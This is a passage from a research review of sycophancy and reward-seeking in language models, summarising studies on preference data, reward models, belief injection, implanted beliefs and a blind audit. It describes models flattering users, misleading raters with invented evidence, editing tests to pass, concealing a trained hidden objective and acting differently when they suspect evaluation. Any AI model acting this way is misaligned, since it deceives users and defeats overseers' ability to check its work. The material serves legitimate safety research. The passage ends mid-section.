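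The Chatbot Arena data fit that conclusion badly. The gap there was widest for invalid moral and interpersonal claims, and the overall gap grew from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes, while in HH-RLHF it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. Chatbot Arena's voters wrote the prompts themselves, the situation in which Shapira and colleagues expected self-agreement to be strongest. But the comparison only weakly supports their conjecture, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions.

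Raters may also be rewarding warmth. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compares preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three other datasets. The preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. In the antibiotics case, a rater might choose the answer that sympathises with a tired parent and hardly notice which treatment it recommends. A reward model could still learn to favour antibiotics from such choices if the sympathetic answers also tend to agree.

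### Convincing falsehoods against corrections

Ordinary preference data rarely include a choice between a well-argued falsehood and a well-argued correction, so Sharma and colleagues built such pairs. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. To get a persuasive sycophantic response, they instructed a model to deceive, sampled 4,096 responses and kept the one a reward model scored highest. They compared it with a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", and with a correction that explained the mistake.

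The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic response above the bare correction 95% of the time, probably in large part because the sycophantic response was a polished paragraph and the correction was a single dismissive sentence. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest of eight levels of misconception it still scored the false response higher 45% of the time.

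Difficulty was based on how likely Claude 2 rated each misconception to be true. The reward model may therefore have failed on some of the hardest claims because it could not identify them as false, rather than because it favored agreement. Sharma and colleagues also warn that a few of the 266 statements may be true.

Five crowdworkers then compared each sycophantic response with the explained correction, without looking anything up. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters were not the users who held the beliefs, so the experiment tests whether a good argument can fool a non-expert, not whether people reward their own opinions. For a developer the result may be just as worrying, because collecting more ratings from the same kind of rater would not fix the problem.

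### Optimising against a reward model

Scores on hand-picked pairs do not show what happens when a developer optimises for the reward. Sharma and colleagues optimised for it in two ways and got mixed results.

In the first, they drew up to 32 responses per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 and kept the one that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest. Choosing from more responses made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. When they added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation the reward model scored, the responses it selected were consistently less sycophantic than those it selected without the request.

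The second test tracked sycophancy during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes about poems, and more likely to praise or criticise a text according to whether the user liked it. The same reward model therefore reduced one kind of sycophancy in the first test but was associated with an increase in the second. The theory allows for this because the direction of the change depends on the prompts and on the responses the model already tends to give. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

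The reward model's weakness was clearest on the hardest misconceptions. When it chose among 4,096 responses from a model told to be sycophantic, it still picked a sycophantic one about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that picked a truthful response whenever there was one would have reduced this to about 25%.

These experiments used 2023 models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer reward models, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark, and found that sycophancy persisted. The paper also tried to remove biases by finding the direction in a reward model's internal activations that corresponded to each one and subtracting it. This worked reasonably well for length and for dislike of uncertainty but not for sycophancy, apparently because no single direction captures it.

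When Fein and colleagues added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. A model that corrects a user cautiously may therefore score lower than one that confidently repeats the user's mistake, even if the reward model does not favour agreement itself. Several of the newer reward models penalised long answers, whereas older ones had favoured them, which shows that developers can change a bias but also overshoot.

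### Sycophancy from data that favour correction

Blank and colleagues studied OLMo-3-7B, whose sycophancy more than doubled during preference training, and scanned nearly all of its 260,000 preference pairs. They used Claude Sonnet 5 as the labeller, giving it the user's last message and the two final responses in random order, without indicating which response was preferred. It labelled whether the user had taken a stance and whether that stance was true, then scored how strongly each response endorsed it.

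Only about 33,000 pairs involved a stance at all. The informative ones are those in which exactly one response endorsed the user's stance:

| User's stance | Pairs where one response endorsed it | Endorsement was the preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1,481 | 87.3% |
| Unverifiable | 822 | 49.6% |
| False | 3,761 | 10.6% |

Training on this dataset made the model give in more often, even though the dataset strongly favours correcting false beliefs and would have reassured a developer auditing it.

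The scan provides little evidence about human raters, because people did not choose the preferred responses. GPT-4.1 usually chose them, except where the preferred response was simply the one from a larger model.

To measure how much the source of the responses mattered, Blank and colleagues trained 15 versions of OLMo, each on responses from a different pair of models. The log of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in how sycophantic the trained versions became. The contrast between the responses seems to matter, since training on the preferred responses alone produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy. Removing up to 60,000 pairs that a detection method had linked to sycophancy left the model as sycophantic as before.

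The rise during preference training is for challenges such as "Are you sure?", which do not suggest another answer. When the user named a particular wrong option, the model switched to a wrong answer 97.5% of the time before preference training and 96.7% after it. Training on these pairs made the model more likely to abandon its answer when questioned, but the rate at which it gave in to a user who supplied an answer was already too high to rise much. The test forced the model to reply with a single letter, which probably made it give in more often than it would in conversation.

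Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found a similar pattern across three sycophancy benchmarks and three families of open models, which they tested after each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Both papers found that Tülu 3, one of the open models, became slightly less likely to abandon correct answers during preference training. But when Blank and colleagues retrained it on responses from a large and a small model, it abandoned correct answers more than twice as often.

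Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may deserve more of the blame for sycophancy than human preferences. Their evidence strongly supports the role of training data but gives weaker support for the claim that human preferences matter less. AI models also chose the preferred responses in Tülu 3's preference data, so the results for two of the three model families cannot rule out human raters as a cause. The results do show that models can already be sycophantic before preference training, which may then amplify the tendency.

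### Approval without correctness

A more direct test is to train a model on a reward that stands in for human judgement and then ask people to rate its output. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this for two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

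The study used two reward models for the question-answering task, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward depended on whether the code passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the simple checks raters had written in a pilot study. Thirty-five raters then judged the answers, with the passage and three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Raters approved more outputs after training, but the outputs were barely more correct. The last column covers problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

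| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar ratings | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The raters had not become careless, since they spent the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions and slightly longer on the programs from the trained model. That model had learned to answer questions with consistent arguments and convincing invented evidence. Its programs were harder to read, and even the faulty ones often passed the tests that raters wrote. Because the raters came to the passages with no opinion, the model had learned to persuade them rather than to echo a view they already held.

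Later work has made these numbers much harder to interpret. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training pipeline had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models received no passages. Because the model could not learn to answer correctly and the reward could not measure correctness, training could improve little except persuasiveness. They also found that about a third of the programming problems were cut off.

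Chandna and colleagues reran the question-answering experiment that used general preferences. They used a newer model, prompted it to reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passage again but kept the newer model, it learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the missing text.

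An earlier version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* (2025), includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that truncation is common in practice, and that they withheld the passages from the reward model because real raters lack the time to check long documents. The second argument has some merit, but scalable oversight is meant for models that know more than their evaluators, and the model in this experiment usually had no way to know the answer either.

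The 2024 study is best read as evidence of what training does when the reward cannot track the truth, and is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that production systems trained on users' feedback have done so. They did not repeat the human study, so it remains unknown whether raters would catch the corrected model's remaining mistakes more easily.

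## Experiments that tell the model what its evaluator thinks

Preference data show what training rewards, but not how a finished model responds when told its evaluator's opinion. Experimenters often study this by belief injection, which compares a model's answers to the same question with and without a stated opinion. If a model gives a particular answer with probability p₀ without a stated opinion and p₁ when someone endorses that answer, the effect of the opinion is p₁ − p₀. Subtracting p₀ accounts for the fact that the model would sometimes have given that answer anyway.

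The same two numbers give an estimate of s, the share of questions on which a model echoes. If it otherwise answers as before, then

p₁ = s + (1 − s)p₀, which gives s = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀).

A model that gives a wrong answer 20% of the time on its own and 60% of the time when a user endorses it has an s of 0.5. Many experiments use only questions that the model first gets right, so p₀ is close to zero and the rate of switching is an estimate of s. Most of these experiments use the opinions of ordinary users, so the estimate applies to evaluators only if models treat them the same way.

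### The first tests on assistants

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues tested models on prompts in which users described their views, and found that the answers sometimes followed those views. Sharma and colleagues ran four tests, meant to be closer to ordinary use, on five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

In the first experiment, the assistants commented on mathematics solutions, arguments and poems. Their comments were more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. In the second, the user challenged an answer by asking whether the assistant was sure, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In the third, the user suggested a wrong answer but added "I'm really not sure". Even this lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Meta's Llama 2. The fourth used 15 famous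 poems that every assistant could attribute correctly. When the user named the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error.

### Choosing a side for the judge

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied the question within an oversight method in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They told models about the judge they had to persuade, in debate or consultancy, and let the models choose which side to argue.

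To find out what each model thought, Carro and colleagues first collected 300 questions without agreed answers: 250 moral scenarios, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction, and 50 contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. Four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times, with instructions to take a clear stance. The researchers counted a model's most common answer as its prior belief. They then paraphrased the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its stance, which left 145. Repeated answers were very stable, with the four models averaging between 0.01 and 0.02 on an entropy scale where 0 means always giving the same answer and 1.10 is the maximum. Carro and colleagues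 still call this a relatively weak way to measure belief, since a model can repeat an answer consistently for reasons other than believing it.

Next they wrote judge personas by hand to conflict with those beliefs. In one scenario, a model had put duty ahead of retribution, so they described the judge as vindictive and inclined toward vigilante justice. They told the model that its goal was to convince the judge and win, and asked which of two stances it would defend in front of that judge. As a control, they asked the same question without describing the judge.

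In both debate and consultancy, the models frequently abandoned their earlier stance when given a persona and rarely did so without one. McNemar's test, which compares paired yes-or-no outcomes, gave p < 0.0001 in both settings. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where no opponent would challenge them, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. The prospect of an opponent therefore did not reliably keep models to their own views.

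The result is hard to interpret because the models were told to win, and a model can follow that instruction by picking the judge's side without changing its mind. The behaviour is still relevant to oversight, since training on a judge's verdicts would create the same goal without any instruction. But the experiment does not show that models would pick the judge's side unprompted. It also did not test personas that agreed with the model or were irrelevant to the question, so it does not show how much any description of a judge would change a model's choice.

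Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the contests with instructions to be objective and never received the persona. Echoing the persona therefore could not raise a model's score the way it would with a judge who held those views, so the experiment does not measure score inflation. It also cannot show that switching made the models less accurate, because the questions have no correct answers.

Switching may even have made the models win less often. All four were more persuasive when they defended a stance that matched their prior belief. Carro and colleagues take this as support for debate's premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the judge may simply have shared the models' moral views. On a given question, it picked the same stance in about 78% of the consultancies and about 85% of the debates, whoever was arguing. Carro and colleagues themselves attribute this largely to the judge's prior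 beliefs. A different AI judge, GPT-5, compared individual arguments by the same model and rated those that went against the model's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models argue badly for what they don't believe, so it is more likely that the judge favored stances it already agreed with.

### Arguments and long histories

Newer models still adopt users' opinions, and the form of the conversation strongly affects whether they do. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 claims about politics, science, philosophy and economics. Another AI model played a user who agreed with the claim, disagreed with it or was undecided. In the direct version, the user pressed the model for its opinion over five turns. In the indirect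 version, the user argued for a side over five turns and never asked what the model thought. The paper calls the indirect version a debate, although the model's opponent is the simulated user and not a second AI debater.

An AI judge classified the model's last reply. A model counted as sycophantic on a claim if it endorsed the claim to the user who agreed and rejected it to the user who disagreed. It counted as holding a position if it leaned the same way whoever was asking. The table gives the share of the 38 claims in each category for six of the models.

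| Model | Sycophantic, direct | Sycophantic, indirect | Held a position, direct | Held a position, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.2% | 94.7% | 21.1% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% | 86.8% | 31.6% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 76.3% | 39.5% | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | 36.8% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 31.6% | 23.7% | 55.3% | 60.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3% | 7.9% | 50.0% | 60.5% |

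Across all 13 models, the median sycophancy rate rose from 50.0% to 78.9%. The paper's abstract describes a two- to threefold increase, but the rate more than doubled only for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick.

In the indirect version, the simulated user added both pressure and reasons, including facts and international comparisons. A model that concedes a good argument may be doing what it should, but the same model also conceded to opposite arguments about the same claim, which is more suspicious. Each conversation presented only one side, but a well-informed model should already know the main arguments on the other. The clearest failures were on scientific topics, where some models that had defended vaccines, climate science or evolution under direct questioning gave way to a user who argued against them.

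A model can also pick up a user's opinions from a long chat history. The 38 participants in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* each used a chatbot for two weeks and sent 90 queries on average. The researchers then had five models give personal advice with and without this history, and an AI judge checked whether the replies found any fault with the user. Adding a memory profile of the participant made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more agreeable, Claude Sonnet 4 33% more and GPT-4.1 Mini 16% more. GPT-5.1 did not change significantly.

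Some of the effect had nothing to do with the participant's views. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable when given a participant's real conversations, but also 15% more agreeable when given synthetic conversations that belonged to no participant. Comparing real histories only with no history would have made the whole 25% look like mirroring. Explanations of political topics gave better evidence of mirroring. Participants rated how far each explanation reflected their own views, and the ratings were about 0.25 to 0.5 points higher on a four-point scale when the model had inferred their politics accurately.

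### When models yield

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, varied the question, the model and the pressure in a single experiment. Eight models answered 200 questions with their reasoning modes switched off. A scripted user then pushed a particular answer for three turns, using one of 13 approaches: plain repetition, eight that added a fallacy such as an appeal to authority or popularity, and four that added emotion. The table shows how often the model ended up endorsing the pushed answer, excluding conversations in which it had already endorsed that answer before any push.

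| Type of question | Model endorsed the pushed answer |
|---|---|
| Common or clinical fact | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzle, one clue refutes the pushed answer | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzle, 4 to 16 clues needed to refute it | 29.7% |
| Quantity that nobody could know | 8.0% |
| Contested policy | 13.1% |
| Personal choice | 77.0% |

The puzzles give the cleanest comparison. The researchers wrote pairs of questions about the same puzzle with the same clues. To measure how hard each question was to check, they used a solver to find the fewest clues needed to rule out the answer the model was pushed toward. Every model yielded more often on the question that was harder to check, by between 7 and 43 percentage points.

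The researchers' full statistical model had a fit of 0.523 (McFadden's R²). Removing question type lowered the fit by 0.485, removing the choice of AI model by 0.139, and removing the pressure tactic by 0.009. The ranking of the first two depends partly on which questions the researchers included, because facts and personal choices are so different that any test containing both will make question type look important. A model that endorses someone's own plan also hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Models differed widely even on the same type of question. On contested policy, Grok 4.3 endorsed the user's side in 0.4% of conversations and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 51.4%.

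The finding about tactics is more reliable, because every question appeared with all 13 versions. Plain repetition succeeded 15.0% of the time, fallacies 12.9% and emotional appeals 13.2%. Of the endorsements that lasted to the end, 84% began right after the first push. Most of the effect seems to come from the model learning what the user thinks.

Yang and colleagues also found that, among the harder puzzles, models gave way in 3.5% of conversations about those they could usually solve before any pressure and 35.5% of conversations about the rest. With reasoning at its maximum, Claude Sonnet 5 solved all of the harder puzzles and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 98%, and neither gave way on any of them. Without reasoning, Sonnet had given way 19.2% of the time and Luna 12.5%. Reasoning helped less on personal choices, where there was nothing to check. Sonnet's rate of endorsement fell from 44% to 25%,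 but Luna's stayed at about 90%.

A single sycophancy rate for a model can therefore mislead. Claude Sonnet 5 almost never gave up a fact in this experiment, but it adopted the user's claim 78% of the time in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues. That experiment used harder questions. The model had first answered half of them wrong, and on the other half the user endorsed the wrong option that another model rated most plausible.

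### Whether yielding is reasonable updating

Some of this movement may be sensible. An opinion is evidence if the person who holds it is right more often than chance. Suppose a model is 80% confident in one of two possible answers, and an evaluator who is independently right 70% of the time prefers the other. By the same arithmetic as for a rater and an adviser, the model's confidence should fall to about 63%, so it should keep its answer. If its confidence had started at 60%, it would fall to 39%, and the model should switch. A model that updates reasonably would therefore switch mostly on questions it finds difficult, which is what Yang and colleagues found with the puzzles. The user in their experiment was always wrong on those puzzles, but a model that could not solve them could not have detected this.

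Shapira and colleagues make the fullest case for this interpretation. Models followed a trustworthy source more readily than the user, and they adopted a false claim more often as the source's stated record of accuracy improved. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's more often than the user's. Sycophancy toward the user alone would not produce this pattern. However, an unsupported claim influenced models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

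Shapira and colleagues also removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, which made the models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources too. Instructions against sycophancy had a similar side effect in frontier models. The more an instruction reduced deference to the user, the more it reduced deference to a trustworthy source, with a correlation of 0.87. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that the same attention heads, which move information between parts of a text, carry a user's preferred answer however the user phrases it. This would be consistent with a general channel for claims, but the finding covers only opinions.

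A shared mechanism does not make the amount of movement reasonable. Shapira and colleagues describe sycophancy as updating that gives a user's assertion too much weight. An experimenter needs a standard to decide how much weight is too much.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, propose two. The first compares sources. They ask a model how likely an outcome is, given some evidence, and then repeat the question with an unnamed person predicting the outcome and again with the user predicting it. Any extra movement in the last version counts as sycophancy. The second standard is the model's own consistency. They ask the model for its prior probability of the outcome X and for the probability of the evidence E with and without X, and calculate what it should conclude:

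P*(X | E) = P(E | X)P(X) / [P(E | X)P(X) + P(E | ¬X)(1 − P(X))].

Suppose a model's prior for X is 0.5, and it gives the evidence a probability of 0.8 if X is true and 0.4 if X is false. By Bayes' rule, it should then give X a probability of 0.67. Suppose it instead reports 0.70 when the prompt contains no opinion, 0.75 when the prompt includes a third party's opinion, and 0.85 when the opinion is the user's. Attributing the opinion to the user rather than a third party raises the report by 10 points, and the model's error grows from 3 points with no opinion to 18 with the user's.

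Neither standard requires an answer key, so both would work on moral questions like those of Carro and colleagues. Atwell and colleagues applied both standards to forecasts of how conversations would end and to judgements of morality and cultural acceptability, and found sycophantic shifts across several models. The shifts usually increased error in models that already overreacted to evidence, but could reduce it in models that underreacted.

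Both standards have flaws. A user may know more than an unnamed third party, for example about a conversation they took part in, and would then deserve more weight. The Bayes calculation leaves out the opinion, so a model that rightly learned from the opinion would appear to be wrong.

If an experiment tells a model an opinion and records only whether its answer changes, it can't show whether the model treated the opinion as evidence or merely echoed it, because either could change the answer. This limitation applies to the wrong-answer test of Sharma and colleagues and to the arguments in Nogueira and colleagues. Varying the reliability of the opinion's source is more informative, because it should affect a model that weighs the opinion as evidence but not one that merely echoes the user. Varying who will see the answer, as Shapira and colleagues did with their private grader, tests for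 approval-seeking, although a prompt about the audience may not override what the model learned about graders in training.

An experiment can also reveal something that has no bearing on the right answer. Whether a user wrote a poem is almost no evidence of its quality, so updating on evidence cannot easily explain why assistants praised poems more when users claimed to have written them. Likewise, a judge's support for vigilante justice is no reason to think vigilante justice is right. The main rival explanation for the switching that Carro and colleagues found is the instruction to win, which they could have tested by asking each model for its own view after it had read the persona.

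Even a reasonable update can contaminate oversight. The model that was 60% sure is more likely to be right if it adopts the evaluator's answer, but its agreement is then not an independent check. For an independent check, the evaluator needs the answer the model would have given without knowing the evaluator's view, even if that answer is less likely to be correct.

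## Experiments that change what the model believes its grader rewards

Adding an opinion to a prompt can show how a model responds to a view it has just read, but not whether it also follows preferences it learned from a grader during training, since those preferences are present in every conversation.

A model trained by a grader that favours antibiotics may have learned only a habit of recommending them, or it may be reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward-seeker as a model that represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Under this definition, a grader can also be a monitor that watches the model in use. A reward-seeker may value approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

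A model with the habit and a reward-seeker earn the same scores as long as the grader keeps rewarding the same answers. If both believed that the grader now rewards advice against antibiotics, only the reward-seeker would change its answer. Experimenters can therefore tell them apart by changing this belief. A "belief" here is information that the model gives when asked and may act on.

### Why a prompt is a poor test

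The easiest way to change what a model believes its grader rewards is to state it in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They gave models short Python tasks and told them in an attached note that the grader rewarded one coding style and that another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. They then swapped the two preferences and measured how much the code changed.

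The method worked on models instructed to please a particular party. It also showed that two checkpoints of o3, saved early and late in its reinforcement learning, leaned toward the grader, but neither consistently leaned further. With the note in the system or developer prompt, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. With the note in the user's message, the late checkpoint had the larger gap when the grader opposed users (69 percentage points, against 56 for the early one), and the two were about the same when the grader opposed the leadership (48 and 50).

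GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, was even less stable. With the note in the user's message, its two gaps were 19 and 40 points in the grader's favour. After the researchers added a short string that looked like the label of a hidden test, the gaps became 9 and 5 points against the grader.

The researchers attribute this to models recognising the conflict as a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 wrote "maybe this is trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI?" A model that suspects this may side with OpenAI because it thinks the real grader will reward that choice. It would then look well behaved while still choosing whatever it thinks the grader rewards, which is the behaviour the test is supposed to detect.

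The case against prompts is good but not conclusive. The researchers judged the method a failure partly because it did not show the rise in reward-seeking they expected over training. The o3 checkpoints rarely voiced a suspicion and then chose against the grader, and the late checkpoint was worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps. The better evidence against prompts is that moving the note or adding one line could change the result so much.

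### Training a belief in

Synthetic document fine-tuning puts the belief into the model's weights. Another language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and company memos, set in a world where some claim is true. The experimenters then train the model to predict this text, much as it learned from its original training data. The test prompt no longer has to mention the claim, so the model has less reason to be suspicious.

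*Believe It or Not* (2025) examined what makes documents effective at implanting a claim in a model. The most important factors were that the documents agreed with one another and directly reinforced the claim. The apparent credibility of the sources had little effect. Højmark and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that implanted claims behave much like ordinary knowledge. Models apply them to related tasks, maintain them under hostile questioning and have internal representations of them close to those of real facts.

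*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used invented documents to train a model to accept whatever facts appear in a tagged part of its prompt. The model believed these facts more firmly than an ordinary model would, but gave them up under pushback more easily than models trained on documents about one specific fact.

### Teaching a model its reward model's biases

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) used invented documents to deliberately build a reward-seeking model. They made up 52 biases for reward models, such as favouring recipes with chocolate even where it was unsuitable, favouring Python code with unidiomatic variable names, and penalising answers that recommended seeing a doctor. They generated 522,670 documents about a fictional Oxford study that had discovered these biases, and made clear that the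 biases did not reflect what users wanted.

The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, on the documents. It then gave the correct answers to multiple-choice questions about the fictional study an average probability of 90%, up from 42%. At this point it had learned about the biases but barely acted on them.

Next they trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and held out the other five. To get example answers, they told the model to maximise its reward-model score and let it plan in a hidden scratchpad. They deleted the instruction and the planning, removed every example in which a held-out bias could have applied, and trained the model on what remained. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for each of the 47 biases it exploited and to penalise it heavily for mentioning reward-model biases at all.

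The table gives the share of opportunities to exploit a bias that the model took.

| Stage | 47 trained biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After imitating examples | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The original rates are above zero because any model sometimes shows these behaviours, such as putting chocolate in a recipe. The held-out column matters most, because it shows that the model adopted those five behaviours more than twice as often as before, although nothing in the later training rewarded them. The effect was much weaker when the researchers skipped the documents and kept the rest of the training, so the model seems to have been using what it had read in them. Five biases is a small sample, but two other ways of choosing them gave similar results.

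The model also picked up new biases from articles it had just been shown. The researchers gave it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models gave higher scores to answers with code blocks, and asked about an unrelated article on solar panels. The model sometimes put its answer in a code block. For comparison, the researchers used articles about the biases of other groups, such as mathematicians. The original model adopted the biases from both kinds of article about equally, but the trained model adopted those attributed to reward models more often.

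A model like this could do real harm in the antibiotics case. If it believed that its grader penalises referrals, it might leave out the advice to see a doctor, even though it had learned that users would be better off with it. But Marks and colleagues deliberately trained the model to have this tendency, partly by telling it to maximise reward when it wrote the examples. A version trained without the examples also developed the tendency, though it was still rewarded for exploiting the biases. The experiment shows that a model can generalise from some of a grader's known mistakes to others, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

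### The blind audit

Marks and colleagues then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model without telling them anything about its training. Simple questioning was unlikely to be enough, because the share of replies in which the model discussed reward-model biases, on prompts designed to expose it, had fallen from about 40% before the reinforcement learning to 3% afterwards.

To succeed, a team had to trace the model's odd behaviour to its knowledge of reward-model biases and list more than 90% of those biases. The hours below show how long a team took to discover that the model had this knowledge.

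| Team | Access | Succeeded | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Model weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | No | More than 70 |

Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. A researcher on Team 1 fed the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours, looked at which features became active, and found one linked to the invented documents. Team 3 wrote the opening of the model's replies as a fake private note about what it should avoid mentioning, and the model's continuations brought up reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for those phrases when a search for a recurring fictional name turned up one of the invented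 documents.

All three successful teams found the documents, although these made up only 0.01% of the pretraining data they received. Their success is less encouraging because a real model would probably learn what its grader rewards from scores, not from documents describing it. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also found that an ordinary text search using Team 1's sentence ranked one of the documents twentieth, so finding them did not require examining the model's internals. Team 4, whose members came from outside Anthropic, identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. An outside auditor who can only talk to a model might do no better.

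### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues wanted to measure reward-seeking in models that nobody had deliberately trained to seek reward. They first implanted one preference at a time and found belief transfer, in which a model infers one party's wishes from another's. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it about a fictional EU law requiring a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and adopted the style. A model that learns what a grader rewards could likewise infer that users want the same thing, and follow the grader's preferences to help those users.

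Their solution was to implant two opposing preferences:

1. Pick a behaviour f that has a clear opposite. In Python, for instance, a programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop.
2. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader G rewards f and another party D prefers the opposite, ¬f.
3. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
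4. Give both copies the same tasks, without stating either preference, and compare how often f appears.

If R is the rate of f, the measure is

Δ = logit R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − logit R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f),

where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)). A positive Δ means that the model follows the grader more than the other party. A model that always writes loops, whatever anyone prefers, gets a Δ of zero.

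The logit matters when a behaviour is very rare or very common. A rise from 1% to 10% and a rise from 45% to 54% are both 9 points, but the first multiplies the odds by 11 and the second by 1.4. On the logit scale, the rises are 2.4 and 0.36.

The opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. EU law served as a control because a coding model has little reason to care about it. Besides comprehensions, the experiments used two other choices with no correct answer: single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. Each party had the same number of documents, of nearly the same length. The documents described only what the party wanted, not how AI models behaved, because a model might have imitated that behaviour without caring who rewarded it.

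### Checks on models with known targets

Nobody knows in advance how reward-seeking an ordinary model is, so the researchers first tested the measure on models whose targets they had chosen. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, every version followed its own target. The version trained to please the grader showed an 81-point gap in the grader's favour when users wanted the opposite.

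On three of the four coding tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader when the grader and users conflicted. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to its training. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader, and this version was the least consistent of the three when asked whom it served, naming users 82% of the time. Its training did move the measure toward users on all four tests. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The measure is therefore easier to trust for comparing versions of a model than for deciding whether a single model is a reward-seeker.

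A second check used models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained them on programming tasks. This cheating is a form of reward hacking. A model can reward hack without being reward-seeking, because it can learn one trick without any idea of a grader. A model that hacks in many ways is more likely to have learned to pursue whatever the grader rewards.

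In gpt-oss-120b, the gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the reward hacker. In Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, it rose from 2 to 15. These figures are for comprehensions on the short Python tasks, averaged over the three opposing parties. Redwood had independently judged that the gpt-oss model absorbed the hacking more deeply. The invented documents did not mention the tricks either model had learned, so the larger gaps suggest a broader tendency to please the grader.

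### How o3 changed during training

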